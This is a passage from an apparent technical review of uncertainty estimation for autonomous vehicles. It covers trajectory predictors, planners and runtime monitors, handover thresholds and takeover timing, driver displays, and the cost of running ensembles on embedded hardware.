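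One possible reason for Trajectron++'s low score is that its forecasts were too wide. Their average entropy at 8 seconds was 4.61, compared with 2.74 for HAICU. Circular bell curves with these entropies would have standard deviations of 2.4 m and 0.95 m, and 95% radii of 5.9 m and 2.3 m. Having to stay about 6 m away from every predicted position of its neighbours would slow a car in traffic, and the car with Trajectron++ did make little progress.

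Shah and colleagues tested the effect of width by multiplying all the predicted covariances by a constant before the planner used them.

| Covariance multiplied by | Radius multiplied by | HAICU score | HAICU progress | HAICU time to collision | Trajectron++ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 2.3 s | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 2.4 s | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 2.3 s | 0.58 |
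| 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 3.2 s | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.8 s | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.8 s | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 2.4 s | 0.43 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 2.0 s | 0.47 |

Halving Trajectron++'s radius to about 3 m, close to HAICU's, barely improved its score, so width is not the whole explanation. Shah and colleagues argue that Trajectron++ misses some plausible manoeuvres altogether, so the planner avoids the wrong places. Scaling the covariance cannot add a missing manoeuvre. In one of their scenes, Trajectron++ failed to predict that a car behind would turn right, while HAICU predicted it.

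HAICU scored best when its covariance was cut to a third, which suggests that its forecasts were too cautious, but the gain of 0.04 is no larger than the standard error. The results only partly support the clear trade between progress and safety that Shah and colleagues report. Narrower regions brought more progress and a shorter time to collision, but wider regions brought no more safety, because they also shortened the time to collision. The standard errors for time to collision were 0.7 to 0.9 seconds. Trajectron++'s overall score fell fairly steadily as the covariance grew. Its progress and time to collision were erratic, which is how Shah and colleagues describe its response to scaling as a whole.

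These were separate runs, and HAICU's unscaled score was 0.73 instead of 0.79. If they also used 8-second plans, as Trajectron++'s similar scores suggest, repeating the test changed HAICU's score by almost as much as its lead over the baseline. An engineer trying a new predictor should therefore repeat the closed-loop test several times, with a constant-velocity baseline each time.

### Which uncertainty can change the plan

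A car doesn't need equally good forecasts for everyone around it, and Yang and colleagues use this to save computing time. For each obstacle, their robot adds up the probability of a collision at every future step of its latest plan. It uses the slow, accurate predictor only for the obstacles with the highest totals and the fast predictor for the rest. If time runs out, it ignores the least risky obstacles. The table gives the share of 500 runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision, with the average number of steps in brackets.

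| Time for prediction | Both predictors | Accurate only | Fast only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 93.0% (167) | 71.0% (120) | 93.8% (193) |
| 45 ms | 96.0% (174) | 94.2% (164) | 94.4% (193) |
| 60 ms | 97.0% (175) | 97.4% (170) | 95.8% (195) |

At 30 milliseconds, the accurate predictor alone could cover only some of the obstacles. Its average of 120 steps looks efficient only because it excludes failed runs, which were mostly the difficult ones. At 60 milliseconds, the robot did slightly better with the accurate predictor alone than with both predictors. Combining them helped most between 30 and 60 milliseconds.

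An obstacle can also be dangerous without its uncertainty mattering, if the car has to go round it whatever it is. SIGMA, the method in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, therefore seeks more information only when the answer could improve the plan. The car can send an image to a large vision-language model in the cloud, which recognises more objects than the car's own software but takes time to answer. To decide whether to ask, SIGMA estimates the expected planning gain:

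gain = average over plausible scenes of (J₀ − J) / J₀

Here J₀ is the cost of the best plan for a cautious version of the scene, in which every uncertain object takes up extra space, and J is the cost of the best plan for one plausible version of the real scene. The cost rises with deviation from the intended route, control effort and jerky driving. Suppose a detour round an unknown object has a cost of 10. If there is a 50% chance that the car could pass the object at a cost of 6, and it must otherwise take the detour, the gain is 0.5 × (10 − 6)/10 = 20%. SIGMA queries the cloud only if the gain exceeds a penalty for the query and the delay, and if the answer should arrive before the car reaches the object.

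In CARLA, a driving simulator, the researchers compared this with querying every 5 seconds. On a 110-metre route with four unknown objects, SIGMA made two queries instead of four and finished in 22.35 seconds instead of 24.09. With a fixed interval of 5.5 seconds, the car finished in 23.53 seconds, so about a third of SIGMA's advantage came from the unlucky timing of the 5-second interval. At a crossroads, SIGMA cut the time from 23.40 to 17.28 seconds because the car sent a query while stuck behind a slow, unfamiliar vehicle and then overtook it.

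In a set of slower drives, fixed intervals were faster than SIGMA by about 0.7 seconds with no unknown objects and by 0.8 seconds with one. With two, SIGMA was 2.2 seconds faster and its success rate was more than 6% higher. This fits the argument, since the timing of a query matters more when the answer could change the plan in several places.

However, the formula gives a negative gain when an object turns out to be further into the lane than the cautious scene assumed, because the best available plan is then worse. This is when the car most needs the information. The standard definition of the value of information avoids the problem by comparing two plans in the same real scene, the one the car would have followed without the answer and the one it would follow with it. SIGMA's version works only if the cautious scene is cautious enough and the car notices that an object is unfamiliar.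 On test images, the car's detector recognised only 61% of the unknown objects as unknown.

### Uncertainty inside end-to-end planners

An end-to-end planner is a single network, so it may not produce a list of objects with covariances that engineers could use in a chance constraint. Some of these networks do produce an intermediate map or set of objects, and researchers have added uncertainty estimates to those.

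*SUPER-AD* uses cameras alone and produces a map of the road as seen from above. For every pixel, it predicts the class scores and how uncertain they are, draws samples from them, and averages the results into a probability p that the car can drive there. It then converts p into a safety score:

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

H is the entropy of p in bits, which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. A pixel scores 0.95 when p is 0.99, 0.71 when p is 0.9 and 0.52 when p is 0.7. The score depends only on p and ranks pixels in the same order, but it penalises moderate doubt much more heavily. Each candidate path is scored by its lowest-scoring pixel, and the planner discards any path that crosses a pixel marked as non-drivable. To stop the car from leaving its lane just to avoid uncertain pixels, training also rewards staying near the lane centre when a human driver did so.

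SUPER-AD, which uses only cameras, scored 87.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark of real driving scenes. The best other camera-only planner scored 84.6, and the best planner with both cameras and lidar scored 88.3. On the second version of the benchmark, SUPER-AD scored 84.26 and DiffusionDrive, a camera-and-lidar planner whose planning component SUPER-AD reuses, scored 83.96. The lead was larger on a selection of difficult scenes, where SUPER-AD scored 69.74 and the best other planner scored 67.27.

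Most of SUPER-AD's improvement on the difficult scenes came from adding the road map. The basic network scored 59.70 there. Adding the map without uncertainty raised the score to 66.55, adding uncertainty raised it to 69.19, and the lane rule raised it to 69.74. Uncertainty thus contributed about 2.6 points of the 10-point gain. Attaching uncertainty to lines on the map instead of pixels gave a score of 59.02, slightly below that of the basic network. In these tests the other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the scores don't measure how well the planner would handle traffic that reacts.

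Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniUncer*, attach a spread to the points that outline the map and the surrounding vehicles. Their network turns these spreads into input features for the planner. It also uses the spreads to control a gate, a set of factors between 0 and 1 that determine how much the planner relies on past information, such as the car's earlier speeds. On nuScenes, they compare the planned path with the one a human driver took.

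| Network | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, the original planner | 0.61 m | 0.08% |
| With map uncertainty | 0.61 m | 0.08% |
| With vehicle uncertainty | 0.57 m | 0.11% |
| With both | 0.56 m | 0.09% |
| With both and the gate | 0.57 m | 0.07% |

Vehicle uncertainty brought the path closer to the human driver's but also raised the collision rate, which fell again once the gate was added. nuScenes has only about 6,000 validation frames, so a change of 0.01 percentage points corresponds to less than one frame, and the rise from 0.08% to 0.11% to about two. The path error is better evidence, although DiffusionDrive also reached 0.57 m without any of these additions.

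Gao and colleagues added vehicle uncertainty to DiffusionDrive and raised its score on a difficult set of scenes in the second version of NAVSIM from 25.9 to 26.7. Adding the gate raised it to 28.7. The test has two stages, one with real images and one with artificial views that contain visual errors. The complete system improved from 39.6 to 43.4 on the artificial views but fell from 65.5 to 64.1 on the real ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that uncertainty estimates help most when perception is unreliable. This is plausible, but they never tested a gate without uncertainty estimates, so the larger part of the gain may come from relying less on the car's past motion.

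Neither network keeps the probability of a collision below a stated limit. Engineers can inspect SUPER-AD's map and UniUncer's spreads, but training determines how the planner responds to them. To get a guarantee about the resulting path, an engineer has to test the finished planner from outside. Chang and Ahmed's correction could do this, because it doesn't depend on how the planner chooses its path. But it needs a forecast of the surrounding traffic to estimate the clearance, and engineers would have to recalculate the correction whenever they retrained the network.

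## Deciding when to hand over, and telling people

A chance constraint protects a pedestrian only if the car has detected her and its forecasts roughly cover what she may do. A separate component, called a runtime monitor, has to check whether both conditions still hold. The Tesla software that failed to warn drivers of fog and glare in time is one example. A monitor raises an alarm when some sign of trouble exceeds a threshold. The sign might be a disagreement between camera and radar, a label that keeps changing, or a drop in the distance at which the cameras can pick out lane markings.

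Many monitors check for inputs unlike the training data, using feature distances or disagreement within an ensemble. Such inputs are rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones, and one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Out of a million images, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and about 10,000 familiar ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. At ten images a second, it gives a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring five flagged images in a row would prevent fewer false alarms than one might expect, because consecutive images are similar and tend to be flagged together.

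The network may still label an unfamiliar image correctly, for example by recognising a bus covered in an advertisement as a vehicle. Conversely, the ensemble that placed a child 12 metres too far away would have raised no alarm, because its members gave similar estimates. Engineers therefore need to know how often the system is wrong when the monitor gives a particular reading.

### Estimating error from outside the model

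One way to find out is to use an *uncertainty wrapper*, a method Kläs and Sembach proposed in 2019. Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute behind the method, reports in *DIN SPEC 92005* that a 2024 German specification uses wrappers to illustrate how engineers can meet its requirements.

A wrapper estimates a network's error from the surrounding conditions, without looking inside the network. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes one for a network that reads traffic signs. The wrapper records factors that affect image quality, such as rain or a dirty lens. A decision tree uses these factors to sort test images into groups, so that the error rate is similar within each group, and each new image gets the error estimate for its group. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

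| Conditions | Test images | Misread signs | Error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, clean lens | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Rain, clean lens | 3,000 | 60 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Dirty lens | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.7% |

Using the upper limit allows for the chance that the test images were unusually easy. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) groups wrappers with conformal prediction as methods that work from outside the model and can offer statistical guarantees.

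These rates hold only in conditions like those of the test. The wrapper therefore also estimates the probability p that the car has left them, for example by comparing its GPS position with the region the tests covered. Nobody can test everything outside that region, so *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) assumes the worst and counts every such case as a failure:

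total error ≤ e(1 − p) + p

Here e is the error rate within the tested conditions, and p is the chance that the car is outside them. In rain, e is 0.025. If p is 1%, the total is 0.025 × 0.99 + 0.01, or 3.5%. If p is 5%, the total is 7.4%. In the paper's own example, p grows with time, partly because road authorities keep changing the signs.

The estimate is unreliable if the list of factors is incomplete. If the engineers forgot low sun, the wrapper gives an image with glare the same 0.7% as one taken in clear weather. A sign half hidden by a branch also gets 0.7%, because the estimate is based on the conditions and not on the sign. The groups also have sharp boundaries, so a little more rain can more than triple the estimate. The method in the 2022 study is meant to reduce these jumps. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI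 Models* (2023) extends the method to systems that combine a series of inputs, such as a car's repeated images of the same sign as it approaches.

### Setting the threshold

Let p now be the probability that an estimate is dangerously wrong, M the cost of a missed danger and F the cost of a needless alarm. If the monitor stays silent, the average cost is pM. If it raises an alarm that always prevents the harm, the average cost is (1 − p)F. The two are equal at

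p* = F / (F + M)

and the monitor should raise an alarm whenever p is higher than this. If misreading a sign is 20 times as bad as a needless alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The wrapper in the table would then raise an alarm for a dirty lens but not for rain, unless the car might also have left the tested region. For a possible pedestrian, M might be 1,000 times F, which gives a threshold of 0.1%. Engineers would need thousands of test cases to check whether a stated probability of 0.1% is correct.

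Even correct alarms don't always prevent the harm. If drivers act on only half of them, the threshold for the sign rises from 4.8% to 1/11, or 9.1%, because each alarm does less good. Frequent false alarms make drivers less likely to act, which is a reason to prefer responses the car can carry out by itself.

If the monitor's score is not a probability, engineers can choose the threshold from a *risk-coverage curve*. They rank test cases by score, hand over the most doubtful first, and plot the error rate among the remaining cases against coverage. Coverage here means the share of cases the system handles itself, not the share of true values inside a range. The table gives five points on such a curve for 10,000 invented cases, with the same penalties of 20 for an error and 1 for a needless handover.

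| Share handled by the system | Errors among these | Remaining error rate | Needless handovers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 2.0% | 0 | 4,000 |
| 95% | 95 | 1.0% | 395 | 2,295 |
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% | 845 | 1,745 |
| 80% | 24 | 0.3% | 1,824 | 2,304 |
| 60% | 12 | 0.2% | 3,812 | 4,052 |

Handing over is worthwhile where the curve is steep. The first 500 cases handed over contain 105 errors, or 21%, and the next 500 contain 50, or 10%. The 1,000 after that contain 21, or 2.1%, which is below the 4.8% threshold, so the best of these five points is 90%. At 60%, there are so many needless handovers that handing over nothing would be better.

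A monitor that ranked cases at random would give a flat curve at 2%. If the curve levels off well above zero, the monitor rates the remaining errors as safe, and catching them would mean handing over nearly every case. The cases must also be whole decisions, such as "is it safe to cross?", rather than detections, because a missed pedestrian produces no detection and would be left out of the curve. The table also assumes that whoever receives a case always gets it right, but a driver who was watching a film may not.

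### From slowing down to stopping

A car can respond to a possible collision in several ways, and the milder responses should have lower thresholds. Suppose the car will hit someone with probability p if it carries on, and that hitting someone counts as a loss of 1,000. Slowing down adds a loss of 1 and prevents 60% of the harm, while stopping adds 50 and prevents 95%. The expected loss is then 1,000p for carrying on, 1 + 400p for slowing down and 50 + 50p for stopping. Slowing down is therefore the best choice when p is between 0.17% and 14%, and stopping is best above that. Uber's software had no such middle range in which the car would only slow down.

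Slowing down is the mildest response, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) ties a car's maximum speed to how far ahead it can detect objects. The regulation covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. To be approved for 130 km/h, a car must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. The minimum is 75 metres for 90 km/h and 46 metres for 60 km/h. The car must also adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range. If fog cuts that range from 150 to 75 metres, a car that follows these figures has to slow from 130 to 90 km/h.

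The next step is to collect more data. A car can edge forward until a parked van no longer blocks its view, or wait a second for a lidar to confirm what the camera detected. This helps only if more data can resolve the doubt and the answer could change the plan, as SIGMA's queries were meant to ensure. Slowing down first lets the car collect more images before it reaches the object.

A robotaxi can also ask remote staff. If an answer takes 30 seconds, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 450 metres before it arrives, so the car usually has to be stationary or have a safe default. The threshold for handing over also affects staffing. If each of 1,000 cars makes 30 doubtful decisions an hour and hands over 10% of them, at 30 seconds each, 25 people are busy full-time, even without a surge like the one Waymo had during the power cut. Expanding to new places also creates new kinds of doubtful decisions.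 According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the company's cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as it expands to 15 US cities and beyond.

A car with a driver can demand that the driver take over. In Level 3 driving, SAE's term for a car that drives itself under certain conditions, a person must stay ready to do so. The United Nations regulation sets out the timing:

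- For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds.
- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather, the demand must come as soon as the car detects it.
- Within 4 seconds, the car must escalate the demand and add a vibration or other warning that the driver can feel.
- If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure it may start at once.

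The car keeps driving in the meantime, and at 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Stopping at the regulation's normal braking limit of 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres, so a demand for a planned exit must begin at least 524 metres ahead if the car holds its speed. But the car only has to detect objects up to 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds. That is too little time to leave an obstacle in the lane to the driver, and the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

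The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a demand to take over. Under these limits, a driver who loses consciousness might go 55 seconds before the car begins to stop.

In a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the car has to switch on its hazard lights and stop in the least risky place it can reach, which may be its own lane if it cannot change lanes. It must not move off again without manual input. The manoeuvre needs no human help, but it is the last resort because a car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard.

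### How long drivers need

Whether 10 seconds is enough depends on the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the question and defines takeover time as the interval between the demand to take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In an earlier meta-analysis of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, and averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. This difference matters because much of the evidence comes from simulators, though it may partly reflect professional test drivers who were already watching the road.

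The average takeover time is a poor guide for a safety limit because some drivers take much longer than most. In one experiment in the review, younger drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.79), and older ones took 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84). If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape, then 5% of the younger drivers and 8% of the older ones would need more than the 7 seconds that experiments often allow. About 1% of each group would need more than 10 seconds.

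Drivers also need time after their first input to understand the situation and steady the car. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the time budgets that various studies recommended, and found an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. One study tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below its chosen rate.

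Drivers who respond quickly do not always take over well. In 2013, Gold and colleagues cut the time drivers had to take over from 7 seconds to 5. Drivers responded in 2.10 seconds instead of 2.89, but the results still supported allowing at least 7 seconds. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) likewise notes that quick takeovers can come with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking and large sideways movements.

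If a car asks too early, drivers may see no reason for the request and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a time budget that adapts to the driver, equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. That prediction needs an uncertainty estimate. Older drivers who were reading took an average of 4.3 seconds to make their first input, but a car would have to allow 10.3 seconds to cover 99% of them. A car can adapt the budget only when it has early warning of the problem. In sudden fog, the range of its sensors limits how much time it can give the driver.

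The form of the alarm makes a smaller difference. In one of the reviewed experiments, drivers watching a video took over in an average of 2.42 seconds after a visual signal, 2.23 after a sound and 2.18 after a vibration. Combining the visual signal with a vibration reduced the average to 1.88 seconds. The standard deviations were around 1 second, so takeover times varied more between drivers than between types of signal.

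### Showing drivers the car's doubts

A takeover alarm leaves the driver a few seconds to find out what is wrong. If the car showed its uncertainty beforehand, the driver might already be looking at the road. Early experiments disagreed about how this affects trust. In 2013, Beller and colleagues showed uncertainty with a symbol that had a human-like expression, and Helldin and colleagues showed it with a row of bars. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports that the symbol raised trust and awareness of the situation, while drivers who saw the bars took control sooner but trusted the car less. Kunze and colleagues tried colours on the windscreen in 2018. In 2019 they tried a stylised heartbeat with a number, which helped drivers match their trust to the car's reliability and take over more safely.

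Lower trust is appropriate when the car is unreliable, so Helldin's drivers may have behaved as they should. A display that raises trust in a car that is about to fail does harm. An average trust score cannot show whether drivers trust the car at the right times, so a useful experiment has to vary the car's reliability and check whether drivers rely on it more when it is right than when it is wrong.

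Bars and percentages such as "Confidence 62%" also don't tell the driver what is causing the uncertainty or where to look. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, suggest this as a possible reason for Helldin's result. They also cite Peintner and colleagues, who found in 2022 that both bars and percentages lowered trust and lengthened interaction times compared with no display.

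A continuous display can also compete with the road for attention. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) tested this with 215 people who watched videos in a driving simulator. One group saw the car's uncertainty on a bar beside the video, another had the video interrupted when uncertainty was high, a third had both, and a fourth had neither. Interruptions led drivers to alternate between the video and the road, and the bar strengthened this effect when it warned of an interruption. On its own, the bar made monitoring worse than no display. This is the best evidence here against a continuous display, although the study measured where drivers looked, not how well they took over.

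A warning before the takeover demand has more support. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025; a different Kunze) ran an online simulation with 60 people, varying the traffic and the distracting tasks. With a preparatory alert, participants rated the notice time and their own preparedness higher, and they better understood why the car wanted them to take over. Fatigue, stress and trust also affected them less. Switching away from a very distracting task remained hard, though the alert made it modestly easier. These results are mostly ratings by people at a computer, so they don't show that the alert would prevent crashes.

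Explanations in words give similarly mixed results. Jansen and colleagues describe an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which giving a reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", led to more trust and safer driving than describing the car's action, such as "The car is braking". In another, by Ha and colleagues, explanations linking the car's action to its cause produced the most trust in low-risk scenes. People preferred no explanation in high-risk scenes, which is sensible because a sentence takes seconds to hear.

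A simulator experiment with 64 drivers compared a basic display with one that explained the car's behaviour, in both planned and unplanned takeovers. The dataset's summary, *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), reports that the explanations did not significantly shorten takeover times. The explanations may still help drivers respond correctly after they take control, but a manufacturer could not use this result to justify giving drivers less time to take over.

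On this evidence, a car should not tell the driver about uncertainty that requires no action. When a takeover looks likely, it should interrupt the film and briefly state the cause, and save the sharp alarm for the demand to take over. But drivers will learn to ignore a preparatory alert if a takeover almost never follows, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to show how soon that happens.

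### Passengers and pedestrians

A robotaxi passenger cannot take over the driving, so showing them a probability can worry them without helping them act. To study such passengers, Jansen and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 50 people watched six eight-minute videos of city drives over three days. Colours marked the vehicles, people and signs that real perception networks had detected, and icons showed whether each pedestrian seemed about to cross. The videos kept the networks' mistakes, which appeared as misplaced colours and flickering icons.

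Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3. Mental workload did not change significantly. Every participant saw the visualisations, so the increases may come from getting used to the rides. The networks did not improve over the three days, so higher trust was not a response to better performance. Participants had mixed reactions to inconsistent detections and predictions of pedestrians.

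Participants asked to see the car's planned path and wanted some way to intervene. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* cites an earlier experiment in which showing the planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users added to cognitive load. A passenger in a stopped robotaxi probably needs to know why it has stopped, whether anyone is dealing with the problem and how to get out safely. The car should give this information aloud as well as on a screen, for passengers who cannot see.

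The uncertainty may also be about the passenger. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who was riding home from a party in Los Angeles when firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right. A camera may not distinguish a sleeping passenger from an unconscious one, and the threshold formula applies here too. A needless emergency call does far less harm than a missed heart attack, but a simple check, such as playing a loud announcement and waiting for a reply, can come first.

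Some researchers would also show the car's uncertainty to people outside it. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested this in virtual reality with 26 participants at a crossing without signals. The car either displayed its confidence that it would give way or conveyed uncertainty through its movement. Participants preferred the explicit display, and higher displayed confidence improved their opinion of the car. Pedestrians who rely on the displayed confidence to cross need it to be well calibrated, but they can't check this beforehand.

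## Fitting the estimates onto embedded hardware

A small computer inside the car, wristband or alarm has to produce all of these estimates with limited time, memory and power for each decision. If one pass through a perception network takes 20 ms, five ensemble members run in turn take 100 ms. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car travels 0.4 m during one pass and 2 m during all five. The car can use its measured speed to correct its position estimate for the delay, but it still starts braking 1.6 m later than it would with a single network.

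The table gives the same calculation for other methods, assuming a network of 25 million parameters, each stored in one byte. The last layers, called the head, take 1 ms of the 20 ms and hold 5% of the parameters, and the remaining layers are called the body.

| Method | Time | Distance at 20 m/s | Memory for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with class scores or a predicted variance | 20 ms | 0.4 m | 25 MB |
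| Five-member ensemble, run in turn | 100 ms | 2.0 m | 125 MB |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 full runs | 400 ms | 8.0 m | 25 MB |
| Dropout in the head only, 20 runs | 39 ms | 0.8 m | 25 MB |
| One body with five heads | 24 ms | 0.5 m | 30 MB |
| Ensemble distilled into one network | 20 ms | 0.4 m | 25 MB |

Five processors could run the ensemble in 20 ms, but they would use as much energy as one processor running its members one after another. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) recommends identifying the application's requirements, including limits on computation, before choosing a method.

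### Times on vehicle computers

Published timings for vehicle computers are mostly for single passes, so engineers have to calculate the time and energy an ensemble would need from them. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) timed a small detector, YOLO11n, on Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX. With a power limit of 10 watts, each frame took 22.9 ms and 0.229 joules, though the energy figure was calculated by dividing the power limit by the frame rate, not measured directly. Five such detectors run one after another would need 115 ms and 1.1 joules per frame, giving fewer than nine results a second.

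Software can affect running time more than the number of passes does. *RAMS* (2026) reports a best time on a Jetson Orin of 3.41 ms with GPU acceleration and 127.52 ms on the CPU alone. Five accelerated passes would take about 17 ms, so an engineer should optimise the network before ruling out an ensemble.

Desktop timings are a poor guide to speed on embedded hardware. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) tested six networks that read the state of a driver's eyes, and required 95% of results within 33.3 ms on a Jetson Nano. Only two met this deadline, at 12.7 and 23.6 ms, and the fastest network on the desktop came fifth on the Jetson. Only the 12.7 ms network had time for a second pass within the deadline, but in at least one test condition it recognised no examples of one eye state.

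An average time also hides the slow frames. *FALCON* (2026) measures the time from submitting a frame to receiving the result, which is the time a deadline check uses. For SparseOcc, a network that maps which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, this time had almost no correlation with the number of objects, so a car can't predict a slow frame from how busy the street is. If each pass has an independent 1% chance of stalling, a frame that needs five passes in turn has a 4.9% chance of at least one stall. At ten frames a second, a result would be late about every two seconds. The car needs a rule for these frames, such as using a Kalman filter to carry the last estimate forward.

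### Replacing many passes with one

Bayesian networks, which treat each parameter as uncertain, are demanding to run because each pass needs new random parameters. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (2026) reports that each pass uses 6.2 times as much energy per 8-bit operation as a pass through an ordinary network, so ten passes would use about 62 times as much as one ordinary pass. The paper presents a research chip, intended for search-and-rescue drones, that generates the random numbers with very little energy. It attributes the limited commercial use of Bayesian networks to the computing and memory they require.

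Dropout is easier to add to an existing network, but according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, avoid sampling altogether. Their network passes a mean and a variance from each layer to the next. For example, an input of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 might meet a weight of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two are independent, their product has a mean of 6 and a variance of

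3² × 0.1² + 2² × 0.2² + 0.1² × 0.2² = 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.0004 ≈ 0.25

This is the law of propagation of uncertainty with one very small extra term. On embedded ARM processors, the method was up to 3,900 times faster than sampling. Replacing 100 passes with one can make it at most 100 times faster, so much of the speedup probably comes from the specially compiled code. The method separated the two kinds of uncertainty about as well as sampling did, but the tests used tiny images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. It also assumes a bell curve at every layer, which Klein and colleagues call an extreme approximation.

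### Ensembles on a microcontroller

A microcontroller is a computer on one chip, often with less than a megabyte of memory. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) measured several lightweight ensembles on two microcontrollers. The larger has 2 MB of program memory and typically draws 285 milliwatts, while the smaller has 256 KB and typically draws 25 milliwatts. One network recognised ten spoken words, and another sorted small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes.

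| Method | Speech, smaller chip | Photographs, larger chip | Photographs, smaller chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 85 KB, 161 ms | 344 KB, 58 ms | 188 KB, 291 ms |
| Ensemble of two | 111 KB, 321 ms | 423 KB, 116 ms | Did not fit |
| Early exits | 158 KB, 376 ms | 736 KB, 65 ms | Did not fit |
| Shared body (QUTE) | 93 KB, 173 ms | 355 KB, 60 ms | 201 KB, 298 ms |

The ensemble of two took twice as long as one network and was 1.9 KB too big for the smaller chip. At 25 milliwatts, each speech decision uses about 4 millijoules with one network, 8 with the ensemble and 4.3 with QUTE. A coin cell holding 2,400 joules could therefore power one decision a second for about 7 days with one network, 3.5 days with the ensemble and 6.5 days with QUTE, if the chip used no energy between decisions.

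An *early exit* is a small classifier attached partway through a network. Averaging its prediction with the final one gives an ensemble in a single pass. But the early layers have only partly processed the input, and on CIFAR-10 two simple exits were right 60% and 71% of the time, compared with 84% for the final output. Designers therefore add layers to the exits, which explains their size in the table.

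QUTE puts all its heads at the end of a shared body. During training, each head repeatedly copies weights from an early exit at a different depth, which keeps the heads from becoming too similar. The exits are removed after training. *Distillation* trains one network to reproduce the answers of an ensemble. HYDRA, the version Ghanathe and Wilton tested, has one head for each ensemble member.

The next table gives each method's expected calibration error, in per cent. The digits and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, are two more tasks.

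| Method | Digits | Speech | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 41.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.1 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Ensemble | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Early exits | 10.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Distilled ensemble (HYDRA) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 32.8 |
| Shared body (QUTE) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 28.2 |

No method was best on every task. Dropout harmed calibration on the two smallest networks, which had little spare capacity, and improved it on the other two. QUTE did well on speech but was far worse than a full ensemble on TinyImageNet until larger heads reduced its error to 12.2%. HYDRA did worse than the single network on CIFAR-10, but it was tested with QUTE's small heads and was designed for larger ones. Driving networks are larger than any of these, so the good results on speech are weak evidence that a method would work well in a car. Sharing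 one body among several heads also has a weakness in principle, because if the body gives a mattress the features of a vehicle, all the heads will probably make the same mistake.

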